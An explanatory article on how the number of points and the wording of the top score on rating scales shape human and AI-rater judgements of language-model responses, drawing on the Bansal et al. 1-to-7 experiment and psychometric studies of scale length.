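# Designing rating scales for preference data: how the number of points and the meaning of the top score shape human and AI ratings

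## What a rating scale records, and the 1-to-7 experiment

Preference data are judgements of AI responses that developers collect to train language models or to compare models. The judge may be a person, often a paid worker on a crowdsourcing site, or an AI rater, which is a language model prompted to do the same job (many papers write "LLM judge"). Each judgement is either a rating, which scores a single response on a numbered scale (for example, 5 out of 7), or a comparison, which records which of two responses is better, sometimes with "equal" allowed.

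Developers collect preference data because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the data as a proxy for that formula. He says the proxy works because both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the procedure. Contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI tuned its GPT-3 model on them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusted the language model until its outputs earned high scores from the reward model. The contractors also rated the quality of outputs on test prompts, but OpenAI used these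 ratings to evaluate the result, not to train the reward model.

### Ratings and comparisons

According to Lambert, training on comparisons is still common practice, and ratings are kept mainly as extra information about each response. However, a comparison shows only which of two answers is better, and both may be wrong. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) makes the same point about Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. GPT-4's score of 1162 at the time put it above a smaller model, Vicuna-33B, but didn't show whether GPT-4 made things up 1% of the time or 50%. Ratings on a fixed scale are meant to show how far each response is from a perfect one.

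The drawback of ratings is that someone who rates responses one at a time has to keep the same standard from one response to the next, whereas someone who compares two responses can judge each against the other.

Some projects collect both ratings and comparisons. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), annotators first rated each of two responses on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose one of seven options to show how strongly they preferred one response to the other. Seven numbered options can therefore record either a rating of one response or a comparison between two.

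The usual name for these scales, "Likert scale", blurs that difference. It comes from Rensis Likert, an American psychologist who published *A technique for the measurement of attitudes* in 1932. In strict usage, a Likert scale is the sum of a person's answers to several statements, each answered on a graded scale from strong approval to strong disapproval. A single question about the quality of one response has graded answers but no sum, so careful writers call a 7-point item "Likert-type". AI research uses the term more loosely. Lambert uses "Likert scale" for comparisons, with 1 for "A is much better", 3 for a tie and 5 for "B is much better", and also describes an eight-point version that rules out ties because it has no middle.

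### From an impression to a number

A rater first forms an impression of how good a response is, then chooses the number that best fits that impression.

The impression behind a rating may be unstable. In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often have no settled opinion until asked. They form one on the spot from whatever cues are available, and they interpret identical questions differently. In two datasets of human feedback, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the choice of annotators can evidently matter a great deal even when the scale stays the same.

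Choosing the number can be difficult too. Knowles and Lo, in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, describe a rater who sees a sentence without enough context to know whether its translation is right. Two raters with this doubt may disagree about whether a translation that could be correct should get a perfect score, even though both are following the instructions. A sensitive slider can also add variation, because a slight movement of the mouse can shift the score by a fair amount.

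We can model a rater's impression of a response as a position *u* on a line from bad to good, which the rater divides with six cut-offs, *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*₆. The rater reports 1 when *u* is below *t*₁, 2 when it is between *t*₁ and *t*₂, and so on up to 7, when it is at or above *t*₆. A rater with low cut-offs is lenient, giving higher scores than other raters do to the same responses. Whoever collects the data sees the score but not *u* or the cut-offs, so they can't tell whether a 7 came from a very good impression or a low *t*₆.

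Suppose a worker rates ten of a chatbot's recipes from 1 to 7, and the instructions define 1 as "unusable" and 7 as "perfect". The score range, 1 to 7, is set by the lowest and highest scores allowed. The granularity is the number of distinct scores available, which here is seven. If the form instead offered 10, 20, 30, up to 70, the range would change but the granularity would not. The words "unusable" and "perfect" are anchors, which are descriptions of what points on the scale mean. The worker gives eight of the ten recipes a 7. Three of the eight seem clearly better to her than the other five, but she can't give them a higher score. This is a ceiling effect, in which so many responses receive the top score that the scale no longer separates good responses from better ones. If the developer then improved all eight recipes, the average rating would not change.

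Real scales differ in all these ways. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* page lists GPT-4's ratings of 34 chat models on a scale of 1 to 10, while its *UltraFeedback* page lists GPT-4's ratings on a scale of 1 ("worst") to 5 ("best").

A scale with more points can reveal differences that a coarser scale hides. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) gives the example of a large population judging two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic. If people can only approve or disapprove, both policies might get 60% approval. A finer scale could show that opinions on abortion sit at the two extremes while opinions on traffic sit near the middle. The extra points add little if raters put most of their scores on one or two points.

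### The 1-to-7 experiment

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024), which first appeared in 2023, shows how people and an AI rater use the same seven-point scale. The paper mainly examines whether it matters if developers collect ratings or comparisons, and it found that the two often conflict. The distribution of scores was a preliminary result.

Bansal and colleagues gathered about 5,200 instructions from three existing collections, ranging from everyday requests to formal language exercises, and had Alpaca-7B write five responses to each. Alpaca-7B is a small model that other researchers made by tuning LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instructions with answers. Its responses averaged just under 50 words. The AI rater was GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which the team chose partly because it cost a twentieth as much as GPT-4. It rated 24,600 responses for $150.

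To collect human ratings, the team randomly drew 500 pairs of responses from those that GPT-3.5-Turbo had also compared, which gave 1,000 single responses to rate. Four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each response, for a total of 4,000 ratings. The workers first saw a few solved examples and had to pass a qualification. Thirteen workers did the rating task and another thirteen did the comparisons, at $18 an hour.

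The 13 workers each supplied about 300 of the 4,000 ratings on average, or nearly 8% of the total, so two or three lenient workers could change the shape of the whole distribution.

The prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as the qualities to consider, and it defined only the two ends of the 1-to-7 scale. A 1 meant that the output was "terrible and completely useless and/or can cause real damage", and a 7 meant "a perfect completion where you cannot think of a way to make it better". Two worked examples followed, neither with a numerical score. One response deserved a score "in the lower rung". The other, a definition of a lakehouse, deserved a score "in the higher rung" because the imagined rater could not think of an improvement. That reason matches the definition of a 7, but the example did not assign that score.

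Bansal and colleagues report that people received the same annotation guidelines as the AI, but the procedures differed somewhat. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo to think step by step before giving a score, whereas workers in the main collection picked one of seven buttons and wrote no explanation. The buttons on the rating form reproduced in the paper are labeled only with numerals, so workers had to remember what a 7 meant, while the model's prompt included the definition every time. The prompt also described the AI as one that understands how a human would rate an output, so in a sense its task was to predict the human scores, though the scores it gave differed from them.

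### The scores

The people and the model were similar on one measure, the share of responses they scored above 4, which was about 80% for each. The paper calls these scores "better than average", but 4 is the midpoint of the scale, and the average of the scores given must have been higher.

The workers and GPT-3.5-Turbo differed in how often they gave the top score. The workers gave a 7 to "a large proportion" of the responses, according to Bansal and colleagues, who give no percentage in the text. The model gave it to fewer than 5%. Most of the model's scores were 5s and 6s, with fewer on either side. If about 80% of its scores were above 4 and fewer than 5% were 7s, then roughly three quarters were 5s or 6s, just two of the seven points on the scale.

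The share of scores above 4 depends on where a rater puts the cut-off *t*₄, and the share of 7s depends on where the rater puts *t*₆. The people and the model gave similar results at *t*₄ but very different ones at *t*₆. Two explanations fit these distributions. The more obvious one is that GPT-3.5-Turbo set a stricter condition for "perfect" and otherwise rated much as the people did. The other is that its impressions of the responses varied less, so that few were high enough to pass any reasonable *t*₆. Neither the people nor the model need have disagreed badly with the other about most responses, since the model's score was on average within a point of a human consensus score.

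In a smaller exercise in the same paper, the team asked a few annotators to explain their ratings of 100 responses, which gives some idea of how people arrived at a 7. One instruction asked for a question about how often an event happens, based on a sentence about a military counter-attack. Three people rated one of Alpaca's responses. One gave it a 7 because it "meets the task requirements". Another gave it a 6 and wrote "question is about frequency, followed directions". They gave practically the same reason but different scores, as one would expect if they shared an impression of the response and differed in their cut-offs. The person who gave the 7 did not mention whether the response could be better, although the guidelines made that the test. The team picked these examples for print, and nobody has counted how many of the 7s rested on this kind of reasoning.

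### Good responses or generous raters

Bansal and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that Alpaca's responses were good. They may be right, since most responses were brief answers to fairly simple requests, and a short, correct answer to a simple question may leave little to improve. But lenient raters would have produced the same distribution, and so would a mixture of good responses and lenient raters. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of quality that does not depend on the same raters and scale.

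The paper has one result suggesting that better responses than Alpaca's were possible. In a later stage, human judges compared Alpaca's responses with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, on 553 new instructions. Alpaca's win rate was 33.9%, with ties counting as half a win, so the judges generally found DaVinci-003's response at least as good, and often better. This does not show that any particular 7 was a mistake, because the instructions were different and the responses could be longer, but it makes it less plausible that a large proportion of Alpaca's responses could not be improved.

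The experiment is also dated. Alpaca-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo are models from 2023, and the figure of under 5% comes from one old model with one prompt. Bavaresco (2025) later compared 11 newer models with human judgements on 20 datasets. People and AI raters still spread their scores differently, though the difference can take another form. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour by chatbots, collected total manipulation scores for 1,680 dialogues. The AI rater's totals lay mainly between 20 and 40, while some human annotators had totals ranging from 0 to 120, and even annotators in the same group had different scoring habits.

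To correct for this, the benchmark's makers rescaled each annotator's scores, and the AI rater's, to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This removes differences in raters' average scores and in how widely their scores spread. The human and AI scores then had a correlation of 0.459. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the AI rater is reliable, which seems generous, since a correlation of that size means the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variance. Different scoring habits were part of the gap between the human and AI scores, but a good deal of disagreement remained after the rescaling.

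The 2023 experiment was not designed to test whether the scale itself affected the result. Every rater used seven points and the same two anchors, so the study cannot show how much of the difference between the 13 people and the one model came from the number of points or from the word "perfect". An experimenter would have to keep the responses and raters the same and change one feature of the scale at a time, for example by using five or ten points, or by giving the top score a milder description such as "very good".

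## Choosing how many points the scale has

Raters using a scale with few points have to give the same score to responses they can tell apart, while a scale with many points may require distinctions they can't make. Psychologists have argued over the best number since at least 1924, when Symonds proposed seven. We can calculate how much information a short scale loses, but we need experiments to find out how much harm a long one does, because that depends on which distinctions raters can make.

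### What rounding costs

Suppose the quality *Q* of AI responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a perfectly accurate rater reports only which of *K* equal bins each response falls into. On a five-point scale, a response of quality 0.47 falls between 0.4 and 0.6 and gets a 3. We want to find the correlation between score and quality, which is 1 if the score rises with quality in an exactly straight line.

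Let *M* be the midpoint of the bin, and let *E* = *Q* − *M* be the part of the quality that rounding discards. The scores 1 to *K* are evenly spaced, as the midpoints are, so they have the same correlation with *Q*. A quantity spread evenly over an interval of width *w* has a variance of *w*²/12. The variance of *Q* is therefore 1/12, and the variance of *E* is 1/(12*K*²), because each bin has a width of 1/*K*. *E* has the same distribution in every bin, so it is uncorrelated with *M*, and the variances add up:

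Var(*M*) = Var(*Q*) − Var(*E*) = (1 − 1/*K*²)/12

For the same reason, the covariance of *M* and *Q* is just Var(*M*). Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

Var(*M*) / √(Var(*M*) × Var(*Q*)) = √(Var(*M*)/Var(*Q*)) = √(1 − 1/*K*²)

This comes to 0.866 for two points, 0.943 for three, 0.980 for five, 0.990 for seven, 0.995 for ten and 0.99995 for 100. Going from two points to five adds 0.114, while going from seven to 100 adds only 0.010.

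However, real raters don't use the points evenly. *Do People Use All Response Options*, an article from MeasuringU, a company that studies questionnaires about websites and products, reports how 975 people answered an 11-point question about whether they would recommend a company. At least one person chose each point, but 61% of the answers were on the top three.

The formula can allow for this. If we express quality as a response's percentile among all the responses, it is evenly spread by construction, and only the share of responses at each point matters. A point that takes a share *p* of the responses leaves a variance of *p*²/12 among them, and this loss applies to a share *p* of the total. The correlation between score and percentile therefore cannot exceed

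√(1 − (*p*₁³ + *p*₂³ + … + *p*ₖ³))

where *p*ₖ is the share at the highest point. With equal shares this is the earlier formula again. The cubes mean that one crowded point does far more damage than several sparse ones can make up for. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave roughly three quarters of its scores to 5 and 6. If those two points had equal shares and the other five had 5% each, the limit would be 0.945, about the same as for a three-point scale used evenly.

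The formula also assumes that the rater is never wrong about quality. If a rater's impressions instead have a correlation of 0.7 with quality, and average quality rises in a straight line with the impression, then the correlation between ratings and quality is 0.7 times the formula's value. That gives 0.686 for five evenly used points, 0.693 for seven and 0.700 for 100. Adding points cannot raise the correlation above 0.7, because a longer scale records the rater's errors in as much detail as it records quality.

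### Simulated raters

In that calculation the errors stay the same size however many points the scale has. But a long scale might also make raters less accurate, since someone who can easily tell "good" from "very good" may have no basis for choosing 74 over 71.

Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) simulated both situations in *Don’t Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, using a model similar to the one with cut-offs in the previous section. Each simulated person has a true value drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The program adds a random error to that value and records which interval the result falls in, with cut-offs evenly spaced between −2 and 2. Sun and colleagues then measured how well the order of the scores matched the order of the true values.

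When the size of the error did not depend on the number of points, accuracy rose steeply up to about four to six points and levelled off between five and ten. Adding more points, up to 100, did not reduce accuracy. When the error grew with the number of points, accuracy peaked and then fell. The peak was at seven points if the error grew slowly, five if it grew faster and four if it grew fastest.

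Sun and colleagues consider growing error more realistic, but they assumed its growth rates rather than measuring them in people. At the fastest rate, which is extreme, errors on a 20-point scale have a standard deviation of ten points, twice that of the true values. The simulated people also could not use only every other point, as a real person who found 20 too many could.

Older simulations also support using about seven points. In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) simulated samples of 50 to 500 people answering 30 questions, with two to nine options per question. Reliability and validity both improved as options were added, but hardly at all beyond seven, and the best range was four to seven. A short scale may well reduce reliability and validity more when people rate a chatbot's answer, because they usually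 give only one or a few scores instead of 30 that can be added up.

Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer's *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (1985) studied agreement between two raters, which is closer to preference work. They simulated pairs of raters scoring 200 cases on scales of 2 to 100 points, with 10,000 runs for each condition. When the two raters gave identical scores in 60% of cases, a chance-corrected agreement statistic was 0.54 at seven points and 0.59 at 100. But the simulation kept the share of identical scores fixed as the scale got longer, whereas two people who give the same score 60% of the time on a seven-point scale would surely do so less often on a 100-point scale, though many of their disagreements would be tiny. We can therefore learn little from the result about how well real raters would agree on a 100-point scale.

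### The restaurant and shop ratings

The best-known experiment with people is in Preston and Colman's *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000). The 149 participants, 134 of them undergraduates at the University of Leicester, each chose a shop or restaurant they had visited recently and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 100. They also rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness, on eleven different scales in random order. Ten scales had 2 to 11 numbered points, with "very poor" at one end and "very good" at the other. For the eleventh, they wrote any number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the same questionnaire again.

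| Points | Test–retest reliability | Correlation with overall mark | Separation of high and low markers (*t*) | Ease of use (0–100) | Room to express feelings (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 19.2 | 78.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 16.8 | 81.4 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 18.6 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 20.8 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 20.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 |
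| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 23.7 | 81.0 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 22.3 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 23.0 | 76.7 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 23.4 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

Test–retest reliability is the correlation between a person's scores on the two occasions. It was lowest for scales with two to four points and highest, at 0.94, for those with eight and nine. The drop to 0.90 at 101 points was statistically significant, but people answered that scale by writing a number instead of circling one, so we can't tell whether the format or the number of points caused the drop. Preston and Colman also checked internal consistency, which is how strongly the answers to the five questions correlate with one another. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.86, with no significant differences between scales.

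To test validity, they correlated the total of each person's five answers with the overall mark. Scales with five or more points did slightly better than shorter ones, but again none of the differences was significant. Adding up the answers made even the short scales less coarse than they look. Five answers on a two-point scale can produce six different totals, and five on a seven-point scale can produce 31.

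To measure discriminating power, the ability to tell satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones, Preston and Colman compared the third of people who gave the highest overall ratings with the third who gave the lowest. The three-point scale separated these groups least, doing significantly worse than the nine- and 101-point scales. As a second measure, they correlated each answer with the combined answers about the same aspect of service on all the scales. This correlation rose from 0.87 with two points to 0.95 with five and 0.97 with seven. It was significantly lower for the two-point scale than for all the others, and significantly lower for the three- and four-point scales than for every scale with five or more points.

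People's preferences varied more. They found scales with five, seven and ten points easiest to use and the 101-point scale hardest. They found the short scales quick to use but felt that two or three points gave them little room to express themselves. Overall, they preferred ten points, closely followed by seven and nine.

Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points and consider the popularity of five-point scales less justified. They make a good case against two, three or four points but a weak one against five. The five-point scale did not differ significantly from the seven-, nine- or ten-point scale on any of their measures of reliability, validity or discriminating power. It did worse mainly on how well people felt they could express themselves.

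### Do more points confuse people?

Dawes (2008), in *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, compared scale lengths in separate groups, so each person used only one scale. A research company telephoned randomly chosen members of the public and asked them eight questions about shopping. The five-point scale went to 300 people, the seven-point scale to 250 and the ten-point scale to 185. When the scores were rescaled to a common maximum of ten, the five- and seven-point scales had the same mean, and the ten-point mean was 0.3 lower. The spread and shape of the scores hardly differed.

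On average, people in Dawes's study used 2.9 different points across the eight questions on the five-point scale, 3.6 on the seven-point scale and 4.0 on the ten-point scale. Doubling the number of points from five to ten therefore led people to use about one more point on average. Some survey handbooks advise against long scales because people used a smaller percentage of the points on them. Lewis and Sauro, in *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?*, object that the percentage is a poor guide, since someone answering eight questions on a 100-point slider can use at most 8% of the points, however carefully they answer.

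Lewis and Sauro argue that long scales confuse people when every point has a vague verbal label, but not when the points are plain numbers. They rely on a theory that the psychometrician Jum Nunnally set out in 1978. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than random error. Adding points increases both kinds of variation, but according to Nunnally the variation from real differences grows faster, so reliability keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts. Lewis and Sauro say they know of no evidence that adding points ever lowers it. The drop from 0.94 to 0.90 in Preston and Colman's experiment is such evidence, but it is weak because the format also changed.

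Other studies conflict too. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Haslbeck and others that asked people about their moods six times a day for two weeks, using either seven points or a continuous line. Answers on the line correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems. But in a 2019 study by Simms and others, a personality questionnaire did worse on several measures of validity with a continuous line than with six options. Above about ten points, the effect of adding more points seems to depend on the question and the form, and no general rule has much support.

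### From questionnaires to texts

In Preston and Colman's experiment, each person rated one business of their own choice, so someone who rated leniently both times, two weeks apart, made the scale look more reliable. In preference data, several people may rate the same response, and differences in their leniency add error to the ratings. A reliability of 0.93 for restaurants therefore doesn't mean that workers will rate chatbot responses as consistently.

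Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, ran a more relevant test with computer-generated and human-written texts. They compared two scales: a seven-point scale with a description for every point, and an unmarked line on which raters moved a pointer, whose position the computer recorded as a number from 0 to 100. In one set of experiments, 22 university staff each rated 22 weather forecasts. In the other, eight linguistics students rated 112 short descriptions of pictures. Different people used the two scales, and some repeated the whole exercise later.

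The average scores of the systems that wrote the texts were nearly the same on the line and the seven-point scale, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.96 in the main comparisons. In three of four tests, ratings on the line showed a slightly higher number of significant differences between systems. For the readability of forecasts, for example, they showed 26 out of a possible 55, compared with 23 on the seven-point scale. Raters mostly agreed with each other more on the line for picture descriptions and more on the seven-point scale for forecasts.

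The ratings of picture descriptions could also be checked against a separate experiment, which had measured how accurately people picked the right picture from each system's descriptions. Clarity ratings on the seven-point scale had a correlation of 0.906 with that accuracy. For the line, the correlation was 0.870 the first time and 0.927 when the same people repeated the task. The two runs with the line thus differed more from each other than either did from the seven-point scale. Belz and Kow conclude that continuous lines deserve wider use, partly because their raters strongly preferred them, but the measurements show little advantage either way.

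When the same staff rated the same forecasts again on seven points, the correlation between their individual scores was 0.66 for clarity and 0.70 for readability. Removing all rounding would raise the 0.70 to only about 0.71, while averaging two ratings of each text would raise it to about 0.82 if their errors were independent. A developer with money to spend would therefore gain more from a second rating of each text than from a finer scale.

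In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) found much the same with crowdsourced workers. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 Amazon product reviews, asking how positive or negative the reviewer felt. Workers used seven labeled options, a slider from 0 to 100, or a blank line on which they clicked. Agreement between single ratings was 0.74 for both the seven options and the slider, and 0.64 for the blank line. Correlations with the reviewers' own star ratings were 0.881 for both the seven options and the slider, and 0.877 for the blank line. The slider and the blank line were equally fine-grained but differed by 0.10 in agreement, so the design of the form affected agreement more than the move from seven points to about 100 did. When the ten ratings were averaged, agreement was at least 0.94 for all three formats.

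Han and colleagues recommend the slider as the most reliable and efficient method, though by these figures it tied with the seven options. The task was also easier than judging an AI response, because most reviews make it fairly clear whether the writer liked the product.

Novikova and colleagues (2018) make a stronger claim for continuous scales in *RankME*, where they found that their method made ratings of computer-generated text significantly more consistent than traditional methods did. RankME builds on magnitude estimation, a technique from the study of sensation in which a person gives the first item any number above zero and then chooses later numbers to reflect how the other items compare with it (*Cheap IR Evaluation*, 2020). RankME has raters judge several texts relative to one another in this way. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019),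 which used the method, describes its scale as having no numerical labels and no fixed ends. Either the change in granularity or the side-by-side comparison could explain the improvement. Comparison seems the likelier cause, given how little continuous scales achieved alone in Belz and Kow's experiments.

### Five, seven, ten or 100

A seven-point scale is a sensible default for human ratings of AI responses. It loses about 1% of the correlation if raters use its points evenly, and it did as well as a 100-point slider or line in the two controlled studies of texts.

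Five points are enough when a developer averages several raters or several qualities, because averages can take many more values than single scores. Five descriptions are also easier to write and remember than seven. Data from five-point and seven-point scales can be combined, with some care. Colman, Norris and Preston (1997), in *Comparing Rating Scales of Different Lengths*, had 227 people rate the same services on both and found a correlation of 0.92. They suggest converting a five-point score *x* to seven points with 1.47*x* − 0.40, which turns a 5 into 6.95. The conversion works for averages, but it can't show whether a particular 5 would have been a 6 or a 7.

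A ten-point scale suits raters who give one overall score and complain that seven points are too few. Preston and Colman's respondents found a ten-point scale nearly as easy to use as a five-point one, and much more expressive.

The main attraction of a 100-point scale is that it produces fewer ties. If raters use all the points evenly, two unrelated responses get the same score 20% of the time on a five-point scale, 14% on seven points, 10% on ten and 1% on 100. This matters to a developer who wants to turn ratings into preferences, since a tie doesn't show which response is better. But if a rater would score the same text differently next week, a 71 and a 74 may not reflect a real difference between two responses. Sliders are also awkward on small screens, as Lewis and Sauro point out.

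All of this evidence comes from human raters. AI raters can respond differently to ranges such as 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, so developers have to test those ranges separately.

### More points and the ceiling

One study gives some support for adding points to reduce a ceiling effect. MeasuringU reanalysed a 2019 experiment in which four groups of 54 to 66 people answered two questions about car-insurance websites. The top score made up 64% of answers with three points, 59% with five, 34% with seven and 30% with eleven. Putting the full distributions into the formula for uneven use gives upper limits of 0.88 for five points, 0.96 for seven and 0.98 for eleven. Going from five points to seven helped a good deal, but going from seven to eleven added little.

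These limits assume that everyone who chose a 6 on the seven-point scale thought less of the website than those who chose a 7. Some may avoid the highest number on principle. The experiment had no separate measure of how good the websites were, so it can't show how many of the new distinctions were real.

The top point in that experiment also stood for strong agreement, which people can interpret more strictly when the scale has more points. An anchor such as "perfect" is less open to reinterpretation. If the rater's idea of perfection stays the same, the cut-off for the top score does too, and all the added points fall below it.

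If 60% of responses get a 7 on a seven-point scale and the rest are spread evenly over the other six points, the correlation between score and quality can be at most 0.884. With 101 points and 60% of responses still at the top, the limit rises to 0.885. The extra points allow finer distinctions among the weaker 40% of responses, but the better 60% still all get the same score. To separate those, raters would need a stricter standard for the top score or a scale with no highest number, as in magnitude estimation.

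## Wording the top score and the other points

To separate responses that cluster at the top of a scale, a developer has to change what raters think the top score means or describe the points just below it more clearly. The words on a scale influence where raters put the cut-offs between scores, and the numerals do too, though less obviously.

### Four definitions of the top score

A developer can reserve the top score for a response that the rater cannot think how to improve, equals a reference answer, meets every requirement on a list, or beats a stated share of other responses. An answer in the prompt that Bansal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo shows how much the choice matters. The 64-word answer to "What is a lakehouse?" describes a property near "a lake, stream, or other form of large body of water", typically a family home or a hotel, often with its own beach, docks and boat launch.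 It then lists activities there, from swimming to bird watching.

To apply the first definition, the one in the prompt, a rater must know the subject well enough to spot errors and gaps, and know enough about writing to imagine a better version. The top score is too easy to earn when the task is simple or the rater misses faults. For an essay or a holiday plan, it may be practically unreachable because a determined critic can always suggest an improvement. Even with the lakehouse answer, a fussy rater might object that a stream is not a large body of water and that bird watching is an activity, not an amenity.

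If the top score means "as good as the reference answer", the rater needs the reference and a rule for what counts as equal. The standard is then only as high as the reference. For example, Alpaca had a win rate of 33.9% against DaVinci-003. If DaVinci-003's answers had been the references, between 34% (with no ties) and 68% (with no outright wins) of Alpaca's responses would have earned the top score. A stronger model would earn it more often, and eventually the developer would have to write new references. For open-ended requests, the top score can also be out of reach if raters expect a response to make the same points as the reference.

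The score for the lakehouse answer depends on which meaning of the word the reference's writer had in mind. The answer easily matches "a house beside a lake". But in computing, a lakehouse is a data storage system that combines a "data lake" with a "data warehouse", and the same answer would deserve a 1 if the reference described that system.

When a list of requirements defines the top score, the rater has to know how to check each one. The length of the list largely determines how hard the top score is to get. If a response has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it meets all of them 86% of the time with three requirements, 60% with ten and 21% with thirty. In practice, a response that fails one requirement often fails others too, so the real shares would be higher. Under the 2023 prompt, responses had to be coherent, harmless and "factually consistent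 with the instruction and the input". The lakehouse answer would get the top score because it reads clearly, contains no insults and doesn't contradict the instruction. If the developer added "contains no factual errors", the answer might lose that score because of the stream. The worker who gave a 7 to a response that "meets the task requirements" seems to have used this kind of definition.

Finally, the top score could go to responses that are better than, say, 90% of others. In principle this prevents a ceiling effect, since only about a tenth of responses can qualify. But the rater has to know what the other responses are like, and someone who sees one response at a time can only guess from memory. The developer also has to choose which responses to compare against. If they all come from current models, average scores won't rise when every model improves. If they come from a collection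 made two years ago, most new responses may beat 90% of it, and the ceiling effect returns. On an easy question, it may be impossible for any response to earn the top score. If eight out of ten answers correctly name the capital of France and are equally good, none of the eight beats 90% of the others. The rater can't score the lakehouse answer under this definition without seeing some alternatives, which makes the task closer to a comparison than a rating.

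A list of requirements probably works best for most ratings of AI responses, because two raters who disagree can find the item they disagree about. It works less well for poems and jokes, where a response can meet every requirement and still be dull.

### Raters who miss faults

Under the 2023 guidelines, a 7 depends on the rater's knowledge and effort as well as on the response. Suppose a response has three real faults, and a rater gives it a 7 if they notice none of them. If the rater notices each fault independently with probability *d*, the probability of a 7 is (1 − *d*)³. Even when both follow the instructions in good faith, an expert who notices each fault half the time gives such responses a 7 in 12.5% of cases, and a hurried worker who notices each fault a fifth of the time does so in 51%.

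This is an inference from the wording, and the 2023 experiment did not test it. An experimenter could test it by planting known errors in some responses, then recording which errors each rater found and what score they gave. If the inference is right, experts and hurried workers should give similar scores to the responses without errors and different scores to the responses with errors.

In the cut-off model, the hurried worker may have the same *t*₆ as the expert but a better impression *u*, because the worker missed the faults. Telling this worker to be stricter would lower the scores of good and bad responses alike. Allowing extra time, or sending each response to someone who knows the subject, would probably help more. A cheaper remedy is to have raters write down the most useful change they can think of before they choose a 7. This makes them look for one, though some will then invent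 trivial changes.

Responses rated 7 averaged 48.3 words and those rated 6 averaged 47.7, according to Bansal and colleagues. This suggests that workers did not often mark a response down because it could have said more, since the 7s should then have been noticeably longer. The evidence is weak, because these averages mix instructions that call for a sentence with others that call for a paragraph.

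A language model can suggest an improvement to almost any text, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had to reason step by step before giving each score. That might be partly why it gave so few 7s.

### Replacing numbers with words

The largest experiment on wording took place on an online labor market where the top score had become almost meaningless. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, Garg and Johari (2018) analysed a randomised trial of 66,755 clients, who hire freelancers on the platform and rate them afterwards. The trial added a question to the feedback form and varied the wording of the question and its answers between groups of clients. One group used a numeric scale. The others used verbal scales, some comparing the freelancer with the client's expectations or with other freelancers, and one using adjectives.

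On the numeric scale, 80.6% of clients gave the top score, compared with at most 35.8% on any of the verbal scales. This gap of 45 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The formula for unevenly used points gives a maximum correlation of 0.69 between score and quality for the numeric scale, where 80.6% of scores were at the top, however clients use the other points. The verbal scale with the most top scores had 35.8% at the top, so its maximum is 0.98 if the remaining scores are spread thinly and 0.83 if they all fall on one other point. Even in the worst case, this verbal scale could carry more information than the numeric one.

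The scores alone can't show whether the verbal scales distinguished better freelancers from worse ones, so Garg and Johari looked at whether clients hired the same freelancer again. Rehiring is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the wording of the form, although it misses satisfied clients who have no more work to offer. Garg and Johari conclude that ratings are much more informative when each point has a specific meaning and more of the points are favourable.

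There is little reason to expect an equally large effect with AI responses. A client who gives a freelancer less than the top score may reduce that person's income, and clients have often learned that anything lower counts as a complaint. Someone paid to rate a chatbot has no such reason to be kind. The verbal scales also replaced numbers with words, gave clients more kinds of praise to choose from, and in some groups named a standard of comparison, so the gap between 80.6% and 35.8% can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

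### More points for good responses

A scale with more labels at the favourable end helps because it has more points where most of the responses are. Suppose raters use the labels "very bad", "bad", "neither good nor bad", "good" and "very good", and give them to 5%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 40% of responses. The limit on the correlation is 0.933. The developer then changes the five labels to "bad", "fair", "good", "very good" and "excellent". If "bad" covers the lowest 10% of responses, "fair" covers the next 10%, and the three favourable labels divide the remaining 80% equally, the limit rises to 0.970.

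The drawback of the new labels is that a useless answer and a dangerous one both get "bad". A developer who needs to find dangerous answers would have to ask raters about them in a separate question.

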